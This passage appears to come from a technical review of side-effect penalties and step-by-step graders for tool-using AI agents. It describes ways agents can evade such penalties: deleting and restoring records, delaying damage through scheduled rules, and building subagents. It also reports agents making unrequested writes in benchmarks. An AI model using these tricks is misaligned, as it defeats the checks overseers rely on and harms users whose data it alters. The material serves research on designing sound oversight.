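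In a sandbox where nothing changes unless the agent acts, $I(s)$ is just $s$, and the sum is $\beta$ times the gross change defined earlier. The stepwise baseline improves on gross change when something other than the agent also changes the state. If a simulated colleague adds a meeting while the assistant is working, the meeting appears in both the actual state and the baseline, so the assistant isn't penalized for it. But as with gross change, an agent that deletes and restores a record within a single script still avoids the penalty.

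### Three penalties on four trajectories

In a hypothetical ten-step episode, the agent makes one change in step 3 and either leaves it or reverses it in step 7. Nothing else changes, the distance between the changed and unchanged states is 1 in both directions, and every penalty has a weight of 1. The terminal penalty compares the final state with the starting state. The accumulated penalty adds up the distance from the starting state after each step.

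| Trajectory | Terminal | Accumulated | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested change kept | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Requested change undone | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Side effect left | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Side effect repaired | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The requested change and the side effect get the same numbers in every column because the distance doesn't depend on what the user asked for. With the terminal and accumulated penalties, an agent gets a smaller penalty if it reverses a change, which is good when the change is a side effect and bad when the user requested it. With the stepwise penalty, reversing a change doesn't make the penalty smaller, so the agent has no incentive to undo requested changes, but it also has none to undo side effects.

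The stepwise penalty deters the cleanup exploit. In the earlier example, an agent that took the shortcut and cleaned up gained 0.08. With the stepwise penalty, it would also lose 0.5 for the side effect and another 0.5 for reversing it, leaving it with −0.92. Leaving the side effect in place still gives −0.4, so the agent does best by not taking the shortcut. Increasing the penalty's weight now makes the shortcut less attractive, which it didn't do with the terminal penalty.

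But an agent that has deleted a record by mistake would also be penalized a second 0.5 for putting it back. Penalizing only losses can avoid this. If the distance counts only records that are missing compared with the baseline, deleting a record adds 1 and restoring it adds nothing. The last entry in the stepwise column falls from 2 to 1, the same as for leaving the side effect in place. The agent is no longer penalized for the repair but gains nothing from it, so it will still leave the record deleted if extra calls carry any penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) similarly combines the stepwise baseline with a penalty for negative effects only.

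Some measures that count only losses still penalize repairs. Discounted relative reachability does this in a calendar with just two states, with and without a certain meeting, each one step from the other. Deleting the meeting puts the state with the meeting one step further away. Restoring it puts the state without the meeting one step further away, which the measure also counts as a loss. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty for either change is $(1 - 0.99)/2 = 0.005$. To avoid penalizing repairs, the designer has to decide that having the meeting is better than not having it.

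### Effects that arrive later

Looking only one step back can miss damage that an action causes later. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it will break two steps later. Just after the agent acts, the vase is intact, as it would be in the baseline. When the vase breaks, the baseline starts from the previous step, when the vase was already about to fall. The vase would therefore have broken even if the agent had done nothing in that last step, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

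An office assistant could do the same by creating a rule that deletes 200 old meetings at midnight. The penalty would count the rule as one new record but would not count the 200 deletions.

The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*, a simulated future in which the agent does nothing. The program runs one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state, and compares them step by step:

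| Steps after the action | Rollout from the actual state | Rollout from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | On the belt, intact | Off the belt, intact |
| 1 | On the belt, intact | Off the belt, intact |
| 2 | Broken | Off the belt, intact |

The difference at step 2 lets the designer charge the agent for the broken vase at the moment it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compared the rollouts at a single future step, which is simple to compute but misses anything that happens afterwards. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* compares them at every future step, giving later steps less weight. For its unreachability measure, this amounts to

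$$(1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, d\big(I^k(s_t); \, I^k(s'_t)\big)$$

where $I^k$ means doing nothing for $k$ steps. If $d$ is 1 once only one of the vases is broken and 0 before that, a vase that breaks after two steps costs $\gamma^2$, or about 0.98 at $\gamma = 0.99$. One that breaks after 100 steps costs only 0.37. An agent could therefore reduce its penalty by choosing a slower way to cause the same damage.

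Rollouts are fairly practical in a software sandbox. The grader can copy the environment after each call, let the copy's clock run past midnight, and see which meetings disappear. If the environment is deterministic, the grader needs only one rollout per state, because it can get the baseline's rollout by dropping the first step of the previous state's rollout.

Chance makes the comparison harder. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a person walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent shouldn't interfere when the person is about to knock it over, and shouldn't break the vase itself otherwise. To get both right, random events must turn out the same way in the real and simulated worlds. Krakovna and colleagues don't see how to arrange this outside a simulation, but in a sandbox the designer can reuse the random seed.

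A shared seed doesn't help in a chaotic environment, where, as Lindner and colleagues point out, almost any action leads to a very different future from doing nothing. A strong penalty then stops the agent from acting at all, while a weak one may allow real harm. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular futures, but they knew of no working method for doing this. The problem could affect agents that talk to simulated customers, since a slightly different greeting might change the whole conversation.

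### The open door

Rollouts penalize the agent for a delayed effect when it sets the effect in motion, but they give it no reason to stop the effect afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues show this with an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house, but the agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the episode goes as follows:

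1. The agent opens the door. If it did nothing from then on, the door would stay open and the vase would break. If it had never opened the door, the vase would survive. The agent pays for the vase.
2. The agent is outside with the door open. Doing nothing now leads to a broken vase, so a broken vase is the new default.
3. If the agent walks on to the store, the vase breaks, just as it does in the baseline. The agent pays nothing more.

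Closing the door in step 3 would save the vase, but the agent doesn't get back what it paid in step 1. Suppose a difference in the vase costs 1, and ignore discounting and the position of the door itself. The total penalty is then:

| Penalty | Leave the door open | Close the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, counting any difference | 1 | 2 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, counting only losses | 1 | 1 |
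| One comparison with the inaction baseline at the end | 1 | 0 |

Closing the door also takes an extra step, so the agent leaves it open even if the measure counts only losses. The ordinary inaction baseline gives the right incentive, because the vase would be intact if the agent had stayed at home. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend returning to that baseline and using it with the task reward described in the previous section. They worked out the door example on paper and didn't train an agent on it.

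The earlier agent that turned off backups to import ten thousand contacts would face the same choice. It incurs a penalty when it turns the backups off. If the measure counts any difference, the agent incurs another penalty when it turns them back on, so it would do best to finish the import and leave the database without backups.

Lindner and colleagues criticize the rollouts for assuming that the agent will never act again. An agent that jumps is penalized for a bad landing because the simulation doesn't let it prepare to land. They suggest simulating the future with a different policy, such as the agent's current one.

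That change would fix the door example if the measure counts only losses. If the agent plans to close the door, the vase stays intact in its simulated future, so opening the door adds no penalty. Closing it counts as a gain, which isn't penalized either. If the agent plans to leave the door open, it receives a penalty of 1, so closing the door is the better plan.

The same rule would nearly restore the cleanup exploit. Suppose the calendar assistant deletes a colleague's meeting, planning to recreate it three steps later. Its simulated future is missing the meeting for only three steps, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the penalty is $1 - 0.99^3$, or about 0.03 per record. For five records at a weight of 0.1, the total penalty would be 0.015, instead of 0.5 for leaving them deleted. The penalty treats deleting a meeting and planning to restore it the same way as opening a door and planning to close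 it. But closing the door prevents the damage, whereas the false cancellation notices have gone out before the assistant restores the meeting. A measure that included the attendees' inboxes would detect this.

### Undoing a means and undoing the objective

Closing the door is consistent with the previous section's rule that an agent shouldn't undo effects that are part of the task's objective. The agent opens the door only to get to the store, and the user has no interest in an open door, so the agent should close it. More generally, Lindner and colleagues say that an agent may undo states that were instrumental to the task but not the consequences of completing it.

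The distinction is less clear when one change is both a means to the task and something the user asked for. In an invented example, a department's budget is locked, and a user tells the assistant, "Correct the travel figure, and leave the budget open so that Priya can edit it." The assistant can only unlock the budget by giving all 40 members of staff permission to edit, after which it can remove people one at a time. It would lock Priya out if it undid every means after using it, and it would leave 39 other people able to edit the budget if it never undid a requested change.

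The assistant should keep one effect of the switch and reverse the others, so the distinction has to apply to effects and not to whole actions. Suppose the task reward is 1 if Priya has access and the figure is right at the end, and each changed permission costs 0.01. Ignoring the corrected figure and the cost of extra calls, the assistant's return is:

| Final access | Compared with the start, at the end | Stepwise |
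|---|---|---|
| All 40 people | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Only Priya | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Nobody | 0 | −0.80 |

The comparison at the end gives the right answer here because the task reward covers Priya's access and the penalty covers everyone else's. The stepwise penalty discourages the assistant from locking Priya out, but it also discourages the 39 corrections.

The causal graph that Lindner and colleagues propose could also separate these effects. An agent using it would preserve the edits Priya makes, because they follow from reaching the goal. The same switch granted the other 39 permissions, but they don't follow from Priya having access, so the agent could remove them. If the user had wanted the whole department to edit the budget and mentioned Priya only as an example, the graph would be wrong, and nothing in the software would reveal the error.

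Lindner and colleagues conclude that no existing baseline distinguishes desirable from undesirable offsetting. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for all offsetting, including closing the door, while the inaction baseline allows all of it, including putting the vase back. Because they also object to relying on the task reward, they regard offsetting as an unsolved problem.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

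Both inaction baselines assume that an agent can safely do nothing, but a self-driving car can't. The earlier example of coffee spilled in a car is a particular problem for the stepwise baseline, because doing nothing on a winding road leads to a crash from almost any point. Lindner and colleagues note that the ordinary inaction baseline also fails if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

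Rollouts can also penalize the agent for driving properly. At a bend, if the agent does nothing, the car crashes immediately. If it turns the wheel and then does nothing, the car crashes at the next bend instead. These two futures differ, so the agent is penalized for turning the wheel at every bend. A comment on Stuart Armstrong's post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* calls this the "winding road" problem and says that rollouts need a general fix for it.

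One option is to replace inaction with a better default, which for a car could be following the road. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* acknowledges that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts write a safe policy, but this takes time and isn't always possible. They say someone has to solve this problem before impact penalties can be used for tasks that need continuous control.

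Krakovna and colleagues defend inaction on different grounds. In their view, the baseline represents what happens by default, which may be bad, and is meant to keep the agent from being penalized for outcomes it didn't cause. This works well when a person is eating sushi near the agent, but it is less convincing when the agent is already driving a car, because its own earlier actions are why letting go of the wheel would be dangerous.

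Another possible default is handing control to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy for a setting in which an agent can delegate to a human at every step. Kosoy compares the agent's performance with how well it would do if it always delegated. This comparison doesn't measure changes to the environment, but a stepwise penalty could similarly compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had delegated its last decision.

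Doing nothing is usually harmless for an office assistant, because a calendar stays the same when nobody touches it. The exceptions come in the middle of a job. If an assistant has moved half of a company's customer records to a new system, stopping there may be worse than finishing or never starting.

### Building something else to do the work

An agent that does nothing always matches the stepwise baseline, so its penalty is zero. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong argues that this makes the penalty easy to evade. The agent builds a *subagent*, a second agent that pursues the same goal, and then does nothing for the rest of the episode. The penalty stays at zero whatever the subagent does and however distance is measured.

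The agent might still be penalized for building the subagent, but *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a gridworld in which it avoids this. The penalty there depends on how quickly the agent could reach a red button, compared with the baseline. The agent assembles a robot from three nearby parts and programs it to wait for two turns before doing anything. While the robot waits, the agent could still walk to the button just as quickly, so switching the robot on incurs no penalty. The agent then stands still, and two turns later the robot can act without restriction.

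This is a worked example, and Armstrong didn't train an agent to find the trick. A simple version is still plausible for software agents, because the rule that deletes 200 meetings at midnight is already a crude subagent, and the assistant can stop making calls once the rule exists.

Inaction rollouts address much of the objection. A comment under Armstrong's earlier post points out that if the agent does nothing after building the subagent, the rollout includes everything the subagent will do, so the agent is penalized for those effects in advance, as long as the measure detects them. Armstrong accepts that this restores some of the restriction, but replies that the penalty for building the subagent must also be larger than the penalty for doing the job in an acceptable way. After that one penalty the agent incurs no more, and a capable subagent can arrange its effects so that the measure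 doesn't count them.

The choice of rollout policy matters here too. Armstrong shows that if the rollouts assume a policy the agent doesn't intend to follow, the agent can program the subagent to behave well as long as the agent follows that policy, and to do as it likes otherwise. The rollouts then miss the harm that the subagent actually does. The trick fails if the rollouts assume inaction, because inaction is also what the agent really does next, so the subagent can't tell the two situations apart. It fails for the same reason if the rollouts use the agent's actual policy.

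Attainable utility and relative reachability are *indexical*, meaning they measure what this particular agent can do. Armstrong finds that even with the ordinary inaction baseline, a subagent can get around an indexical penalty for gaining abilities. A robot that ignores the agent's orders can walk past the red button without bringing the agent any closer to it. A penalty for losing abilities is harder to get around. If the agent has to give its own legs to the robot, it can no longer reach the button itself, so the penalty applies.

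A grader that compares database records doesn't have this weakness, because a deleted meeting counts the same whether the assistant or its midnight rule deleted it. Its rollouts still have to run long enough and include everyone the agent might influence. *Low impact agency* notes that an agent could persuade a person to do the work instead of building a subagent. To penalize that, the grader would need rollouts that predict what the person will do.

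### Later attempts at a baseline

Recent work still relies on these baselines. The 2025 paper on self-imagination uses the stepwise baseline, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes inaction as the common choice in research on side effects.

*Low impact agency*, by Danilo Naiff and Shashwat Goel, suggests a compromise. The agent chooses a plan for the next $\tau$ steps, rather than evaluating one action at a time, and compares the result with doing nothing for those $\tau$ steps. It has a reason to undo changes it makes within this window, so it would close the door, but it has no reason to undo earlier changes. Naiff and Goel consider it more dangerous to reverse old changes, because other people may have made decisions based on them. If the twelve attendees have already booked their travel for Thursday, moving the meeting back would do much more harm than moving it back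 a minute after the change.

The compromise works less well for short graded episodes, where the exploit and the repair can take the same number of steps. The shopping agent closes the door one step after opening it, and the calendar assistant recreates the meeting three steps after deleting it. A window of two steps would distinguish these cases, but an agent that has to keep the door open while it carries out five boxes would need a longer window, which would also give the calendar assistant enough time to delete and recreate the meeting. If $\tau$ is as long as the episode, the rule becomes a single comparison at the end.

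Naiff and Goel also describe a 2022 proposal by Charlie Griffin and colleagues that charges the agent for the change in its distance from the baseline:

$$\gamma \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}) - d(s_t; s'_t)$$

This is the potential-based penalty described earlier, but with a moving baseline. Naiff and Goel report that its total also depends only on how the final state differs from its baseline. Closing the door would offset the agent's earlier penalty, but an assistant that deleted and recreated a colleague's meeting would also have its penalty fully offset.

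## Checking every action of a tool-using agent

The penalties in the previous section compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. In a simulated office, a designer can often do without the estimate by recording every call the agent makes, since all the calls pass through software the designer controls. The designer still has to decide what to look for in the record.

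The office calendar example shows how the options differ. In version A, the assistant deletes a colleague's meeting with five attendees to get a search result, then recreates it. In version B, it moves a meeting with twelve attendees to Thursday, as the user asked, and then moves it back.

### A state diff after every call

The smallest change to an existing grader is to compare states after every tool call instead of only at the end of the episode. The grader takes a snapshot after each call and lists what changed since the previous one. It can then check each list against the changes the task permits.

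In version A, the diff after the delete call shows five missing records. The user only asked a question, so the task permits no changes and the episode fails at this point, whatever the assistant does next. In version B, the task permits moving twelve records from Tuesday to Thursday. The first move matches that change, but moving the records back to Tuesday doesn't.

Adding up the sizes of the diffs would give the gross change defined earlier, which also penalizes ordinary work. Checking each diff against a list of permitted changes avoids this, but the designer has to foresee more. For example, the list has to allow for drafts of an email as well as the finished email, which is all a gold database needs to contain.

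Snapshots also take time. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, command-line agents using either of two Claude models averaged 8.8 to 14.5 calls per task, depending on the platform. To check every call, a grader would need about that many snapshots per training episode instead of two. A diff still wouldn't show that an agent had read a private file.

### Rules on calls and their arguments

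A grader can instead check the calls themselves. For version A, a rule could forbid deleting any meeting that the request doesn't cover. The delete call stays in the log after the assistant recreates the meeting, so the grader can still detect the deletion. For version B, the rule has to depend on an argument of the call, and could forbid moving this meeting to any day except Thursday.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026) uses rules like these in a benchmark of 300 tasks. It has 125 rules covering 86 of the tasks, and breaking any one sets the task's score to zero. One task involves eight scheduled jobs, several of them faulty. The agent should report the faults, and it breaks a rule if it deletes any of the jobs. In another task, the agent has to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list contains three people named Zhang. Nine of the 14 models scored zero on all three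 attempts because they wrote to one of the Zhangs without asking which was meant.

An email like that can't be unsent, and a rule that checks calls catches it even if the simulated database keeps no record of sent mail. If the rule needs only the call and its arguments, it can also run before the call takes effect. The calendar could then block the deletion, so the five attendees would never get a false notice.

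Such a rule is weak because it applies to a particular call and not to its effect. The assistant in version A could also free the room by moving the colleague's meeting to midnight or to another building. A rule about deletions would miss both changes, but a diff after every call would show them.

### "Never" and "not at the end"

A designer can also write a condition on the state, $\varphi$, and choose when it has to hold. An ordinary grader requires only $\varphi(s_T)$, that the condition holds at the end. The stricter version is

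$$\varphi(s_t) \quad \text{for every } t = 0, 1, \dots, T$$

In version A, let $\varphi$ be the condition that the colleague's meeting has its original time, room and guests. This condition is false right after the deletion but true at the end, so the assistant fails the strict check and passes the ordinary one. The strict check also catches the move to midnight.

Version B is more awkward because the meeting is initially scheduled for Tuesday and so can't be on Thursday in every state. The designer would have to require that the meeting stay on Thursday once it has been moved there. That rule would wrongly fail an assistant that moves the meeting, discovers that the main speaker is away on Thursday, and moves it back before asking the user what to do.

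A "never" rule can also forbid the only possible solution. Suppose a user wants two meetings to swap rooms, and the calendar doesn't allow two meetings in one room at the same time. The assistant has to temporarily move one meeting to a third room. Here the designer should forbid only leaving a meeting in the third room at the end.

A reasonable way to choose between checking every action and checking only the final state is to ask whether an intermediate state can hurt anyone while it lasts. For example, a private folder should never be open to the whole company, even for a minute, but a line of code that prints debugging information only has to be gone when the agent finishes.

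Conditions on states don't show who caused a change. If a simulated colleague deletes their own meeting, $\varphi$ fails even though the assistant did nothing. Comparing snapshots taken just before and after each of the assistant's calls would avoid most such errors.

### Required and forbidden events

ToolSandbox, the benchmark by Lu and colleagues, combines milestones with minefields, which are forbidden events that cancel all credit. For version A, the milestone could be a correct answer about the rooms, and the minefield could be the colleague's meeting disappearing. The assistant would reach the milestone but still score zero.

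For version B, the designer would need a milestone for the move and a minefield for the move back, or a separate check that the meeting is on Thursday when the episode ends.

This design allows many routes to the same result, but like AppWorld's assertions, it checks only for what the designer thought of. An agent could delete some other meeting that no minefield covers and still get full credit.

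All four designs can detect the deletion in version A. They would also flag an assistant that deleted the wrong meeting by accident and put it back. If any violation scores zero, both assistants get the same grade.

### Rules compared with a language-model judge

Writing rules for every task is slow, so a designer might prefer to have a language model look for violations in the transcript. Ye and colleagues tested this on more than 2,000 runs by five models. Their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, received the full conversation, including every tool call, and the grader's source code. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations (44%) that the rules had caught.

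A lack of information doesn't seem to explain the missed violations. When Ye and colleagues added the complete logs kept by the simulated services, the judge missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms on 50 clean runs. They conclude that a model doesn't reliably apply a rule over a long record, even when the record includes the relevant entries, and they report that the judge sometimes excused the agent's behavior. In a larger sample covering 14 models, the judge was given only the transcripts and missed 37 of 96 violations (39%).

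The comparison somewhat favours the rules, because the 27 violations are the ones the rules found. Any damage that no rule covered wouldn't count against them. But the 12 disputed cases appear to be real violations. Two people reviewed each one without knowing which method had flagged it, and the final verdict agreed with the rules every time. The cases included irreversible actions taken before the user had confirmed them and a transaction nobody had authorised.

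Ye and colleagues don't report whether any agent reversed a forbidden action, but their results show that simple programs can find forbidden calls that a judge overlooks. If an agent deleted something and then restored it, the forbidden call would still be in the log, so these programs should catch it too, but nobody has measured how well they do on such cases.

### How often agents make changes nobody asked for

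Step-by-step checks are more useful if agents often make unrequested changes. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* estimates how often this happens on fairly simple tasks. Its final-state graders check that the requested result exists, so they miss extra records and changes to anything not mentioned in the task. To find what the graders missed, the researchers reviewed every request to change data in 2,911 runs by terminal agents, which write their own commands, and 2,914 runs by tool-use agents, which choose from a fixed menu of functions.

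Some tasks only ask for information, as in version A of the calendar example, so any write is unrequested. Terminal agents sent at least one write in 9 of 465 such runs (1.9%) and tool-use agents in 2 of 466 (0.4%). In the clearest case, the task asked the agent to read an access token for a news feed, but with three of the four underlying models, the agent tried to replace the token with a new one. Had it succeeded, anything still using the old token would presumably have stopped working.

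Duplicate records were also rare. Of 200 runs in which a terminal agent had to create a single record, two ended with two records in the same table. One of these passed because the grader checked only whether a matching record existed.

These figures suggest that current agents seldom make unrequested changes when the job is short and involves one system. *Task Success Is Not Enough* found unauthorized changes far more often, but it used different tasks and a broader definition, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The audit doesn't report how many of the unrequested writes the agents later reversed. Reversing them wouldn't have improved the agents' scores, because the graders didn't penalize leftover changes. The low rates therefore don't predict what an agent would do after training with such a penalty.

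### Training on the start, the steps and the end

In *Learning What to Change*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) put step-by-step checks into a training reward. Their agent is a tutor that keeps files, practice records and a profile of what each student has mastered. Before training, it often taught well but corrupted the records. In one case, a student asked for an explanation of conditional probability and a handout. The agent wrote a good handout but also logged a learning event, which made the software update the student's profile even though the student had done no work.

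Logging the same event would be correct if the student had just submitted an exercise, and wrong again if the exercise was already on file. The grader therefore needs to know the request, the starting state and the order of events as well as the final state. Wang and colleagues take a snapshot before the run, after every tool call and at the end, and calculate

$$R = (1 - C)\,\big[\,0.35\,T + 0.35\,P + 0.30\,J\,\big]$$

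Here $T$ is the share of required results the agent achieved, and $P$ is the share of ordering rules it followed, such as reading the source material before writing. $J$ is a language model's rating of the teaching. $C$ is 1 if any snapshot shows a critical violation, such as an edit to a protected file, and 0 otherwise. An agent that edited a protected file and then restored it would score zero, because the snapshot taken before the restoration would show the edit.

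The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks. They then tested it on 60 new tasks, with three attempts at each:

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Strict success, weighted by task category | 51.47% | 80.74% |
| Attempts with strict success | 92 of 180 | 145 of 180 |
| Attempts with side-effect violations | 84 of 180 | 18 of 180 |
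| Attempts that failed a required state check | 63 of 180 | 1 of 180 |

Strict success means the teaching was good and the agent passed every mandatory check without a critical violation. The share of attempts with good teaching stayed at 93.9%, so nearly all of the improvement came from better handling of the records.

This is good evidence that a model can learn from such a reward, but it doesn't show how much the intermediate snapshots helped. Wang and colleagues trained one model with the complete reward and didn't test the effect of removing parts of it. In the handout example, the unwanted profile update was still there at the end, so comparing the first and last states could also have caught it. Wang and colleagues don't say how many violations involved a change that the agent later reversed. A direct test would train a second copy of the model with the same reward but only the first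 and last snapshots, then count the reversed changes in both models.

The improvement was also uneven. When the agent had to explain something without changing the profile, its successes rose from 13 to 30 out of 30 attempts. When it had to review a student's work and update the right parts of the profile, its successes stayed at 12 out of 30. In one of these tasks, the trained agent correctly explained why a Python program had miscounted duplicates, but it updated the profile without first looking at the student's history. In the two smallest categories, updating preferences and editing reminders, successes fell from 6 to 4 out of 6, but six attempts are too few to mean much. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single reward for the whole episode teaches restraint more easily than careful editing.

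### False alarms

Agents often repeat a call because the previous attempt failed. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, terminal agents sent at least two writes to the same address on 61.8% of tasks, and the platforms refused 31% of their write attempts. A rule against repeated writes would therefore flag most runs, though the researchers found duplicates in only two of the 200 runs they checked for them.

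Counting only the writes that the platform accepted would remove many of these false alarms. A diff after every call does this automatically, since a refused write changes nothing. But this approach would also miss a refused attempt to replace an access token, which a designer may want to know about. A grader could instead allow retries of a requested write and record every attempt at a forbidden one.

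Temporary files cause similar trouble. The terminal agents often made mistakes with quotation marks when they typed data directly into a command, so they learned to put the data in a temporary file first. A grader that treated every new file as a side effect would penalize this habit. The designer can avoid that by giving the agent a private folder and excluding that folder from the comparison. It has to be private, unlike the shared folder that held the exported customer list earlier.

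Software can also change records by itself. In the tutoring system, a legitimate learning event automatically updates the student's profile, and a plain diff would count that update as the agent's edit. Wang and colleagues have the grader run the same update rules on its own copy of the records to separate the automatic changes from the agent's edits. This requires knowing the rules exactly, which is easier for a system they had built than for a commercial one.

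### Several writes in one call

Checking every call relies on each call doing only one thing. But an agent with a command line can run a single script that changes dozens of records, or one that deletes a record and restores it between two snapshots.

The remedy is to record requests where they arrive instead of where the agent issues them. In the benchmark by Ye and colleagues, each simulated service logs every request it receives in full, so a script that sends 40 requests leaves 40 entries. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* suggests something similar for real platforms. A small program between the agent and the platform would hold the password, forward permitted requests and log them all, though the researchers hadn't added one to their own system. The tutoring agent is less of a problem because its 16 tools don't include a command line.

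Even a log of requests can miss changes that happen inside the platform. On 12 tasks, the tool-use agents couldn't reach some data through their fixed menu of functions, so they created a script on the platform's own server, where it could do anything their account allowed. The request log would record that the agent had created a script, but not what the script read or changed. A log kept by the database would record the changes but might not record the reads.

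Agents that use a web browser are even harder to check. The researchers left them out of the audit because a click that submits a form looks the same in the record of a run as one that opens a menu. Logs of an agent's requests also don't show what people did as a result. For example, an attendee might have read the false cancellation and booked something else for that hour.

### What people want from a repair

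If any violation results in a score of zero, an agent that has made one forbidden change can't lower its score any further, so it has no reason to repair the damage or avoid causing more. The stepwise inaction baseline has a milder form of this problem, as the example of the agent that leaves the front door open showed. A designer who wants to reward repairs first has to decide what counts as a good repair.

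Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked people about this. They began with 20 people who could program, who compared pairs of written repair plans and explained their choices. From the explanations, the researchers drew eight qualities:

- how completely the plan deals with the harm
- how well it sticks to the main problem
- how likely it is to work
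- how quickly the agent can carry it out
- whether it prevents the problem from happening again
- whether it avoids new harm
- how well it informs the people affected
- whether it respects the user's choices

A comparison of final states measures at most two of these, completeness and new harm, and only for the records it covers.

Another group of people then rated 1,130 pairs of plans. They tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs, even when these were less thorough or did less to prevent the problem from recurring. In the calendar example, recreating the one deleted meeting fits this preference better than restoring the whole calendar from yesterday's backup, which would also erase anything colleagues had added since.

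Informing people and respecting their choices mattered more when an agent was handling mental health support or access to accounts. In one test scenario, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of employee data in a company's public chat channel. In the repair Li and colleagues describe, the agent deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team still has access, posts the file in the right channel, and tells the people concerned what happened. A grader that checked only the final channels and permissions would give no credit for the explanation.

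Raters often disagreed. On the 130 pairs that two people rated, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues see this as a real difference in values, but some of the disagreement may also be noise, since people were judging plans for imaginary incidents written by a language model.

The ratings were still useful. Li and colleagues used them to train a small model to choose among ten repair plans. People then compared the resulting repairs with those the same agent made without this help. Based on a model fitted to these comparisons, the chance of someone preferring the assisted repair was 67%. But the agents in these tests had been told that something was wrong. An office assistant would have to notice its own mistake first, and some harm can't be repaired.

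### A partial refund

Returning only part of the penalty can reward repairs without making the cleanup exploit worthwhile. The scheme below is a made-up example, and none of the studies described here tests it.

Suppose the grader penalizes the agent by $c$ for making a change the task didn't call for, and removes a fraction $\rho$ of that penalty if the agent later restores what it changed. As before, $u$ is what the agent loses by cleaning up, and $g$ is what it gains from a shortcut that the side effect makes possible.

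An agent that has made a mistake has already paid $c$. Repairing the damage gets it $\rho c$ back and costs it $u$, so repair pays if

$$\rho c > u$$

An agent that takes the shortcut and cleans up gains $g$, pays $c$, gets $\rho c$ back and loses $u$. The shortcut stays unprofitable if

$$(1 - \rho)\,c + u > g$$

Putting these together gives the range of refunds that satisfies both:

$$\frac{u}{c} < \rho < 1 - \frac{g - u}{c}$$

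In version A, the five deleted records at 0.1 each give $c = 0.5$. With the earlier values $u = 0.02$ and $g = 0.1$, the refund must be between 0.04 and 0.84. A suitable refund exists whenever $c$ is larger than $g$, so the charge for the side effect must exceed what the shortcut is worth.

| Share returned (ρ) | Gain from repairing a mistake | Return from the shortcut with cleanup |
|---|---|---|
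| −1 | −0.52 | −0.92 |
| 0 | −0.02 | −0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | −0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | −0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.08 |

Different refund values give some of the earlier penalties. A full refund gives the signed penalty that made the cleanup exploit rewarding. No refund gives a penalty for losses only, and a refund of −1 gives a stepwise penalty that also applies to repairs.

A fairly small refund is probably safer, because the upper limit depends on the most valuable shortcut in the environment, which the designer may not know about. The lower limit depends on how much the agent loses by cleaning up, which the designer can estimate by counting calls. At $\rho = 0.2$, the scheme deters any shortcut worth less than 0.42. A repair that worked only half the time would still be worth attempting, because the expected refund of 0.05 is more than the 0.02 the agent would lose by trying.

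The designer could also base the refund on how much of the harm the repair undoes. Suppose the charge is 0.5, with 0.3 for the missing meeting and 0.2 for the five false notices. Recreating the meeting would earn back the 0.3, but nothing would earn back the 0.2. The refund is then 0.6 of the charge, which is within the range. To encourage the openness that Li and colleagues' raters valued, the grader could give the refund only if the agent told the user about the deletion. A language model would probably have to check the message, and it might make the kinds of errors that Ye and colleagues found.

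The scheme needs to identify side effects individually, since the grader should give a refund only against an earlier charge for the same record. It must also exclude requested changes from both the charge and the refund. Suppose it charged 0.025 for each of the twelve records in version B and refunded half when the assistant moved the meeting back. The assistant would regain 0.15 and lose only 0.02. If it had already received its reward for the original move, undoing the user's request would increase its total reward.

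The same thing could happen if the grader wrongly counted a requested change as a side effect. The refund would then replace $p$ in the earlier condition for undoing a requested change, $p > u + f$. Checking all twelve records at the end would discourage the assistant from undoing the change, because it would lose a task reward of 1.0 to recover 0.15.
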